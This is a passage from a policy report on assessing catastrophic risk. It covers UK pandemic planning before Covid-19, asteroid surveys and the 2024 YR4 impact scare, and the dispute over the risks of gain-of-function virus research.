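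The lowest likelihood band includes chances of both one in 1,000 and one in a million. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion at one in 1,000 and $10 million at one in a million. If the catastrophe were extinction, valued at Posner's minimum of $600 trillion, a $10 billion measure that halved the chance would break even at about one in 30,000. That is well inside the lowest band, so the government could not decide whether to buy the measure from a score of 1 alone.

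The impact scale has the same problem at the top, where an accident that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills 800,000 get the same score for deaths. These scales are adequate for comparing storms with rail crashes. They are least precise for very unlikely, very harmful events, which are the ones where a precise figure could change the decision.

Some risks are left off the chart because they are judged too unlikely. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into how the UK prepared for and responded to Covid-19. According to its first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the 2014 and 2016 assessments left out any scenario with less than a one in 20,000 chance of happening in five years. The running example would just have qualified on the sceptics' estimate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If they had said 0.001%, a department that believed them would have dropped the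 risk, and the chart would not have reflected the other group's estimate of 5%.

Ministers can also apply a probability to the wrong event. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% was the chance of any pandemic. None of those three killed anything like 750,000 people in Britain, so the chance of the worst case must have been lower, but a busy minister could easily have taken 3% to be the chance of 750,000 deaths.

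### The scenarios before Covid-19

Before 2020 the government's assessments contained only two worst cases for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was a new disease other than influenza, which planners expected to stay small. Hallett gives the figures from the last three assessments:

| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other new disease | People ill or injured, other new disease |
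|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They relied on 2013 advice from the health department's expert Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens. The committee thought an outbreak like this was likely, but said it could not yet estimate how likely or how harmful anything larger would be. The department in effect planned as if the probability of anything larger were zero. Hallett calls it a significant error to have based the scenario only on SARS.

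UKHSA estimates that the new coronavirus killed about 51,000 people in the UK in the first six months, far more than in the small scenario and far fewer than in the large one, although by then the government had imposed a lockdown. The scenarios' assumptions about control were probably a bigger problem than the gap between their death tolls, since a country that was ready for 820,000 deaths from influenza should have had most of what it needed. The small scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak, and the large one assumed that no countermeasure would have any effect, so neither gave anyone a reason to prepare for contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic.

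Concentrating on influenza was reasonable, because experts throughout the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health. Hallett agrees that it still is. In its 2025 register, the UK government defends the old approach by arguing that any new disease spread by breathing would have a lot in common with influenza, so a plan for one would largely serve for the other. Some witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this, because a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS. That seems fair, since the scenarios were never supposed to predict the year of a pandemic, which nobody could have done.

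The assessments also stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but received only interim plans by two public health agencies, one of them for internal use. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland might have noticed the gap if they had assessed the risk independently. But Scotland largely reused the UK assessment with Scottish population figures, Wales relied on the UK assessment, and Northern Ireland followed the UK's approach. Treating their assessments as independent is the same mistake as counting several experts separately when they all rely on one model.

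### Planning to cope with deaths

The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, that comes to 837,500 deaths. The strategy called for local services to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It stated that containing the virus, either abroad or on arrival in the UK, would almost certainly be impossible.

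The worst-case scenario for influenza left out the effect of countermeasures, because officials thought it would depend too much on the virus to predict. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to learn how bad an uncontrolled disease could be, but it becomes dangerous if planners treat the resulting deaths as inevitable. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, told the inquiry that the unmitigated scenario had encouraged planners to do so. Hancock called this a failure of doctrine. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

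In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to respond to emergencies and recover from them, but less consistently to prevent them. He repeated the point twice in 2014. Emma Reed, whose job at the health department included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

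Because the plans did not include measures to stop a pandemic, nobody had properly assessed the harm such measures might do. Ministers therefore had no ready estimates of the serious harm lockdown could cause when they chose it in March 2020. In April 2022 a government board noted that lockdown partly explained a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and that the official assessments still had no full analysis of the risks of such interventions.

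Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covers political decisions during the pandemic and describes a different failure. By February 2020 the government had a reasonable worst case for the new virus itself and knew that it involved a very large number of deaths, but did not act urgently. Hallett called February "a lost month". Better scenarios alone would not have solved this. A worst case doesn't show how likely it is or when to start acting, and officials always add that it isn't a prediction, so ministers can easily note it and wait.

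### One scenario or several

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the inquiry that the government could not reasonably plan for everything. In her view, the assessment should show which capabilities the country needed, and the government should be able to adapt them quickly. She said that producing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more work than her unit could realistically do.

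Planning for one scenario per risk has practical advantages. The 2025 register covers 89 risks, so three scenarios for each would make 267. With one scenario, hospitals, councils and suppliers work from the same figures, and ministers can compare a pandemic with a power cut. Many preparations, such as arrangements for large numbers of dead and injured, are also useful whatever the cause of the emergency.

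Her argument is much weaker for the few risks that could overwhelm the whole country. The government had ranked pandemics first for years and could have developed two or three more scenarios for them. By the 2025 register's sensible test, another scenario is worth adding if it would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. A pandemic coronavirus that contact tracing could slow would pass this test, but a slightly deadlier influenza probably would not.

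Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, had already reported unease that people might mistake a worst case for a prediction. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. Hallett recommends this too, and wants assessments to cover prevention, how one emergency can set off another, and what the country can do in response.

Hallett also agrees with the Academy that likelihood should count for less in setting priorities, because it is hard to estimate and unlikely disasters still need plans. This is good advice if it means that a low likelihood score should not exclude a catastrophe from planning. But if likelihood counted for very little, ministers, like Mathews in 1976, would have a reason to prepare for almost any disaster and no way to decide how much to spend on each.

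The Dutch national risk assessment keeps more of the range of possible outcomes. A network of research institutes and other expert bodies, including the national public health institute, writes and scores the scenarios, so ministries do not score their own risks. The assessment can include several scenarios for one risk, and analysts give upper and lower bounds as well as a best estimate. An early edition, more than a decade before Covid-19, had separate scenarios for a mild and a severe influenza pandemic.

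But both Dutch scenarios were about influenza, and in 2022 the Dutch Safety Board found that the country had not been well prepared for a long national crisis like Covid-19. A range of severities helps planners decide how many beds to provide, but it doesn't help much with a disease that calls for a different kind of response.

### What the government changed

The UK government responded to Hallett's first report in January 2025. In an update that July, it promised a review of its method, starting late that year, which would consider how to give additional scenarios more prominence (UK government, 2025). It had set up groups of outside experts to challenge the assessments and was developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios.

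The government rejected one of Hallett's main proposals, to stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. It argued that departments have the expertise and contacts in their own sectors. The Cabinet Office now leads on these risks jointly with the department concerned.

The pandemic scenario itself had changed earlier, in the 2023 edition, when officials replaced the influenza pandemic with a more general one. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the register's entry on the subject, also lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection. Yet in the main scenario, half the population still falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, a total of up to 840,000 deaths. Those are the 2011 influenza strategy's assumptions applied to a slightly different population. The main scenario also still assumes that no countermeasure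 reduces transmission, although the entry now lists contact tracing, testing and border measures among the things the country would need.

The Cabinet Office began updating risks as evidence comes in with the 2025 edition, instead of all at once every few years. That edition lists eleven changes to individual risks, none of them to the pandemic scenario. In the 2026 edition, the government gives more prominence to "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It scores the likelihood at 4, or 5–25% within five years, and the impact at 5, assuming that up to half the population falls ill.

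The likelihood score is easy to defend as an estimate for pandemics in general. Officials told Hancock that the chance of one was 3% a year, which comes to about 14% over five years. The score is harder to defend as the chance of a pandemic in which half the population falls ill, because three or four past pandemics provide little evidence of how often one would be that bad.

UKHSA decided not to score disease X. In its assessment, published a month before the 2026 register, the agency said it considered the method inappropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat and expected any such disease to resemble one of its other scenarios. It adapted the 2025 register's general pandemic scenario, called it influenza, and added a separate coronavirus pandemic with 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year.

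## Paying for information and agreeing triggers in advance: asteroids

Astronomers can often calculate where an asteroid will be decades from now, whereas health officials can't find out when the next pandemic will start. A government can therefore pay to learn whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The United States has relied mainly on this approach since the 1990s. Space agencies have also agreed on how probable an impact must be before they warn governments and consider a mission, and in January 2025 an asteroid met those thresholds for the first time.

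### From a remote worry to a survey

Before the 1990s, few officials treated asteroid impacts as a practical problem. In 1992 a report to NASA recommended a 25-year survey to find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Smaller ones could devastate a region but were unlikely to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Two years later astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, which made the danger easier to imagine. In 1998, prompted by Congress, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the objects more than a kilometre wide by 2008.

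By 2003 astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids, and NASA asked a team of specialists whether to search for smaller ones too. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that an object over a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, and one of 50 to 100 metres, roughly the smallest that does serious damage, about once in a thousand years. The team calculated that the asteroids still undiscovered in 2008 would cause an average of about 300 casualties a year worldwide, although in almost every year there would be none. Tsunamis accounted for just over half of that average, but the team used tsunami casualties as a stand-in for property damage.

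The team valued a life at $1.6 million by scaling down an American figure of about $7 million in line with average world income. It recommended finding 90% of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres across, which would cut the 300 casualties to fewer than 30. The search would cost $236 million to $397 million and, under almost all the team's assumptions, would pay for itself in its first year.

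The calculation was generous in one respect, because the team counted all the damage from a catalogued asteroid as avoided, assuming someone would deflect it, but left out the cost of deflection. Still, every search system in that price range returned at least eleven times its cost within ten years, so the search would have been worthwhile even if the real benefit had been only a tenth of the estimate.

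In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found only about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In May 2025 the office responsible for planetary defence still had only one full-time civil servant managing it. But astronomers have found roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, since NASA lists 874 and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered.

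In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that about 40% of some 25,000 objects over 140 metres had been found, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The percentages differ partly because the total is an estimate. At the current rate the search would take another 30 years, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. NASA hopes to finish within 10 to 12 years of launching NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. The Inspector General reports that funding constraints delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and engineers were still building the spacecraft in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *China announces plan to build early-warning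 system for dangerous asteroids* that China is planning its own warning network, with spacecraft to look for asteroids that telescopes on the ground can't see because they come from the direction of the Sun.

Governments searched for asteroids before building defences against them because searching deals with most of the danger by itself. Nearly every asteroid that astronomers find turns out to be harmless for at least the next century, so nobody needs to deflect it. Engineers also need to know an asteroid's size, orbit and structure to design a mission against it, so a defence built before the search might not suit the asteroid that threatened the Earth.

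Discovering an asteroid early also makes it easier to deflect. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. A nudge like this can make an asteroid miss Earth, but only if the small change in course has years to add up. If astronomers find an asteroid days before it arrives, governments can do little except evacuate people.

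### What an answer is worth

In the running example, suppose the government gives equal weight to the two groups of experts, and a research programme could establish for certain which group is right. Without the research, the government should buy the $10 billion measure, which wastes $9.5 billion if the sceptics are right. The research would prevent that waste, but it would save nothing if the worried group is right, because the government would have bought the measure anyway. With an even chance that the sceptics are right, the research is worth up to half of $9.5 billion, or $4.75 billion.

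Information has value here only if it could change the decision. A study that was right nine times out of ten would be worth nothing to this government, because even if it favoured the sceptics, the worried group would still have a 10% chance of being right. The measure is worth buying whenever that chance is above about 4%. A definite answer is worth most to a government that starts near this threshold. If the government initially gave the worried group a 4% chance of being right, a definite answer would be worth about $9.1 billion.

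Delay can quickly use up this value. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over the five years, and the measure protects people only from the day the government buys it. If the worried group is right, each year of waiting loses $50 billion of benefit. At even odds, the expected loss is $25 billion a year, or about $2.1 billion a month. If the answer will take more than about ten weeks, the government should buy the measure now.

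The calculation changes if the catastrophe can happen only on a known date. Suppose that date is five years away, and the measure would work equally well if the government bought it at any time in the next two years. Waiting up to two years then costs nothing, and an answer within that time is worth the full $4.75 billion. Asteroids are closer to this case, because astronomers can calculate the date of a possible impact and engineers can work back from it to the latest useful launch.

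### The agreed thresholds

Two international groups deal with asteroids that might hit the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observers and orbit specialists, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the network issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The warning goes to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs member states.

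SMPAG has a stricter threshold. It considers possible missions when an object over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years, as Kofler, an official at the UN office, explains in *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*.

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how serious a possible impact is. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. Level 0 means the danger is negligible. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, and most soon return to level 0 after new observations. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area, and it merits public officials' attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

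These thresholds are the kind of trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg thought the swine flu programme needed. They can be as low as 1% because at that level governments only receive a notice and space agencies only hold a meeting, so a false alarm wastes little time or money. A threshold for launching a spacecraft would need to account for the mission's cost and the damage the asteroid could do.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

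Astronomers detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. In a review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) examined what followed, using interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. Three centres calculated the asteroid's orbit independently: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA), and an Italian group called NEODyS. All three found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

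| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Astronomers discovered the asteroid |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA expected the figure to keep rising |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN warned the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaked |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN announced that there was no significant risk |

At first astronomers could only narrow the asteroid's width to between 40 and 90 metres. Kofler writes that an impact could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale in late January. The only other object to reach that level or higher in the previous 25 years was Apophis, which in 2004 briefly had a 2.7% chance of impact.

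The three centres never agreed exactly. In late January NASA put the chance of impact at 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. At the peak their figures were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. IAWN issued a warning only once all three put the chance above 1%, rather than combining their figures with a formula. This rule would be dangerous if one group always gave very low estimates, but here the three were within about a factor of two of one another and the wait was short.

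The probability rose because the observations were narrowing down where the asteroid could be while the Earth was still among the possible positions. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross a line a million kilometres long, and every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it sits on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If the next observations remove the part of the line where the Earth is, the chance drops to almost zero. (The real calculation allows for gravity and for some positions being likelier than others.)

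Even after the estimated chance of impact rose from 1.3% to 3.1%, the asteroid had about a 97% chance of missing the Earth, and the rise was no reason to expect a further one. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. On 19 February, the day after the peak, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate, and further observations over the next few days ruled out almost all the remaining paths to the Earth.

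SMPAG had met on 5 and 6 February, when the asteroid was already above the group's threshold. According to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the members decided it was too early for immediate action. Borzych explains that the thresholds were guidance, and that planners could wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May without losing much time. By then they would have all the observations telescopes could provide before 2028.

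This was a good decision, because more information was coming soon and waiting for it did little harm. It also showed that the people who agree a trigger can decide not to act on it. SMPAG limited the risk that it would keep postponing action by publishing its reasons and planning to reconsider around the end of April, or earlier if the threat grew.

As the asteroid's calculated path moved away from the Earth, the chance that it would hit the Moon rose to 4.3% in June 2025. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that these observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

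### What NASA learned

Borzych judged the response a success but found that astronomers might have settled the question much sooner. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely while it is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, before NASA had confirmed that the asteroid had reached level 1 on the Torino scale. The three people who operated the radar were also away for the holidays. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. With it, astronomers could have learned within about a week what took months with ordinary telescopes, and the asteroid would probably never have reached level 3. NASA has since tested automatic alerts at level 1 so that radar operators and other specialists hear sooner.

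Officials also benefited from asking how the probability was likely to change. In mid-January the NASA orbit specialist Davide Farnocchia ran simulations of future observations and told the planetary defence office that the estimate would probably pass 1%. This gave the office about two weeks to prepare its notices and warn senior staff. Other governments could ask their experts the same question, since an expert can often say what evidence is coming, when, and how far it might move the estimate.

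The system depended on very few people. In January, wildfires closed the laboratory in California where NASA calculates orbits, and its servers shut down for the first time in decades. Farnocchia kept working from Idaho, and the European centres continued their own calculations. Borzych recommends more staff, partly because NEO Surveyor and the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now.

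Borzych also recommends changing the practice exercises to match what happened. Mission planning in the exercises usually begins at level 1, which proved premature in the real case. Waiting longer is reasonable when telescopes can follow an asteroid for months, but it would be a poor rule for one about to disappear from view.

### If the asteroid had stayed dangerous

The hardest decision would have come if 2024 YR4 had faded from view while its chance of impact was still several percent. Astronomers would not have seen it again until 2028, only about four years before the possible impact. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* reports that Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defence work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said planners could not have waited that long.

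The laboratory's simulations suggest that one spacecraft like DART could deflect a 90-metre asteroid, but the change in course would take ten years to build up, and fewer than eight were available. The alternatives included using several spacecraft, all of which might have had to work perfectly, and using a nuclear device, which is illegal in space. NASA engineers calculated that a mission launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led that analysis, told Borzych that nobody can currently prepare such a mission so quickly.

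Suppose a mission certain to work had cost $1 billion. At a 3.1% chance of impact, it would have broken even if an impact would have caused about $32 billion of damage. A direct hit on a large city could easily cause that much, but a hit on open ocean might cause almost none. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, so the expected damage depended heavily on where along that corridor the asteroid would land.

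Nobody had agreed who would pay for a mission or authorise it. SMPAG can only advise, and its threshold covers planning a mission, not launching one. The United States leads the world in deflection technology, but none of the corridor crossed its territory, and Scientific American reports that some specialists wondered whether the American government would have helped other countries freely. SMPAG's legal working group was still preparing a report on whether states must act, who is responsible for a mission and who is liable if it goes wrong. Liability matters because a failed deflection could move the impact from one country to another.

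### Why the estimates converged

The three centres used the same laws of gravity and largely the same observations, so they had little to disagree about except how to treat measurement errors. Working independently mainly helped them catch calculation mistakes. It could not reveal errors in the data they shared, so specialists checked the observations and excluded some that relied on outdated star catalogues.

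At least 63 observatories and other facilities supplied more than 500 observations. The measurements were public, so astronomers outside the three centres, including amateurs, could calculate the orbit themselves. This openness caused a minor problem when a newspaper redrew a fairly accurate map that an amateur had published of where the asteroid might land, and added countries to it. But NASA and ESA would have found it much harder to reassure people in late February if nobody else had been able to check their figures.

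The known date also helped, because planners could see how long they could safely wait. Triggers are harder to design for slow hazards such as an AMOC collapse, and for a catastrophe from AI, because these have no known date.

Finally, no industry creates the asteroid hazard. No company stood to lose a product or a permit if the estimate rose, so none had a reason to withhold observations or pay for a lower figure. Astronomers have some interest in others taking the danger seriously, since that brings money for telescopes, but in February 2025 their own observations ended the alarm within a week of its peak.

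## Allowing, pausing or banning dangerous research: gain-of-function

Since 2011 the United States government has allowed gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens, paused it, reviewed it project by project and finally refused to fund the most dangerous kind. Two estimates of the chance that this research starts a pandemic, published six weeks apart, differ by a factor of about 40 million. Further observations settled within two months whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, but virologists who disagree about gain-of-function research have no similar observation to wait for. The people who know the experiments best are also usually the ones who do them.

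### The experiments of 2011

In the early 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Both teams wanted to know which genetic changes health officials should look for in wild viruses.

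According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the US government had funded the work. Its outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended that neither team publish, because the details might help someone make a weapon. In early 2012 influenza researchers agreed among themselves to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Both papers came out in 2012, and the research later resumed.

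### Two estimates of the same risk

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security in Baltimore. It used infection records from American laboratories that handled closely regulated pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of laboratory protection. These laboratories had reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works with a potential pandemic virus.

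Influenza pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. With a world population of about seven billion when they wrote, that implies 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip because it doesn't fit the rest of the calculation. The expected loss is therefore about 1,700 to 1.9 million lives per laboratory-year, compared with the paper's 2,000 to 1.4 million.

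They also used records from a federal research institute, whose staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. From this rate they calculated between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the first set of accident records but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory. His staff work through gloves in sealed cabinets, are vaccinated against the virus, take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure and go into quarantine. For a laboratory of ten people, each of his adjustments lowers Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate by the factor shown here.

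| Fouchier's change | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | Fewer than one on record, instead of four |
| Counting ten workers | 3.4 | The average laboratory in the records had 34 people with access |
| Better containment and training | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness against ordinary influenza |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | 80% effectiveness in earlier studies |
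| Treated, vaccinated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumed, with support from earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact at most, instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Assumed, with support from animal experiments |
| All changes together | About 40 million | |

Fouchier concluded that a laboratory worker's infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible. At that rate, even Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest death toll gives an expected loss of about one life for every 20 years of the laboratory's work. He also thought their death tolls were unrealistic.

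The two 100-fold reductions account for more than half of the gap, measured in powers of ten. Without them, the estimates would still differ by a factor of about 4,000.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) challenged almost every row. They thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection quickly. Quarantine also depends on someone noticing the infection. In three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff took dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers in one laboratory do not protect people in another laboratory that receives such material.

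They also objected to the first row on statistical grounds. By the surgeons' rule of thumb, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15% a year. That is close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby started from, so the absence of infections is weak evidence that viruses are safer to work with.

The most general objection came from the philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues, who argued that when a calculation gives an extremely low probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. Suppose a minister is 99% sure of Fouchier's model but thinks there is a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right. The combined chance of a pandemic is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure, and the expected loss is about 17 lives a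 year. This is a good reason not to base a decision on Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years, though it doesn't make the higher estimates right. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high, including that most such work is done in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires.

The two sides also disagreed about what the animal experiments show about the danger to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well and do less harm in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this undermined the main reason for the experiments, which was to recognise wild viruses that might cause a human pandemic. If only a quarter of the altered viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false, and health officials would not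 know which. Fouchier replied that low risk did not imply low benefit, because researchers can learn how viruses spread through the air without creating one that spreads well in people. This supports the experiments more as basic science than as a way to recognise dangerous wild viruses.

Conflicts of interest made it harder to know whom to trust. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and received European and American funding for it. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the official risk assessment.

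### The pause of 2014 and the assessment

The US government had already announced a pause on 17 October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for any project that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, and officials did not have to show that a particular project was dangerous. Uncertainty about the risks therefore counted against the research, as strong versions of the precautionary principle require.

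Lipsitch and Inglesby counted more than 250 active projects on influenza and coronaviruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The pause affected 18 of them. Some researchers complained that it covered work that posed no pandemic risk, and within about two months officials relaxed it for a few studies, including some on MERS and influenza.

NIH then paid $1.1 million for an independent assessment by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland. Gryphon delivered the 1,001-page assessment in December 2015, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

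Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to the advisory board in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) explains that the study estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than the natural strains that laboratories already handled. It did not try to establish how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. The team also considered it impossible to translate a change in how a virus spreads among ferrets into a rate of spread in a human city.

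Gryphon had practical reasons for this. At a National Academies symposium on the study, the engineer Charles Haas noted the view that poor data, particularly on laboratory safety, prevented an absolute estimate. Gryphon relied partly on interviews with researchers for details of how laboratories worked, such as how often they infected animals, because nobody else had this information.

The comparison still showed that most alterations would not create anything more dangerous than the 1918 influenza virus. The exception was an influenza strain that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected. For bird flu, greater transmissibility was the only change that significantly raised the risk. Gryphon also thought theft deserved as much attention as accidents. If someone stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, that would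 be as dangerous as all the accidental infections.

Other findings supported allowing some of the research. Experiments that changed which animals a coronavirus could infect were critical for developing animal models of human disease, which researchers need for testing vaccines and drugs. Other approaches could replace some of the experiments but not all.

An agency can use a comparative study to decide which experiments to worry about first, just as the *Reactor Safety Study* could rank causes of accidents even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable. But a comparison cannot settle whether the riskiest experiments are worth doing, because that also depends on the absolute risk. An experiment that makes a virus ten times as dangerous as a natural one may be acceptable if the natural virus carries a risk of one in a billion, but indefensible if that risk is one in 10,000.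 Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the absolute risk, and Gryphon's main results did not resolve their disagreement.

Others tried to get an absolute figure from the report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from it a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in the United States causes a pandemic. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that three quarters of the research takes place abroad, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year for the whole world. If natural pandemics have a chance of about 3% a year, as British officials told their health secretary, laboratories would add a risk equal to between about 0.5% and 25% of the natural one. This range is much narrower than the range of estimates in the original dispute, but its upper end is still fifty times its lower end.

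The estimates for misuse are even less certain than those for accidents, which can at least draw on counts of past accidents. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis by the philosopher Michael Selgelid, notes that misuse depends on the unpredictable actions of malevolent people.

### Review project by project

The advisory board could recommend a policy but not adopt one. The White House would lead in developing a policy to replace the pause, according to the summary of the board's May 2016 meeting (NSABB, 2016). The board wanted extra federal oversight for what it called "gain-of-function research of concern", a small class of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

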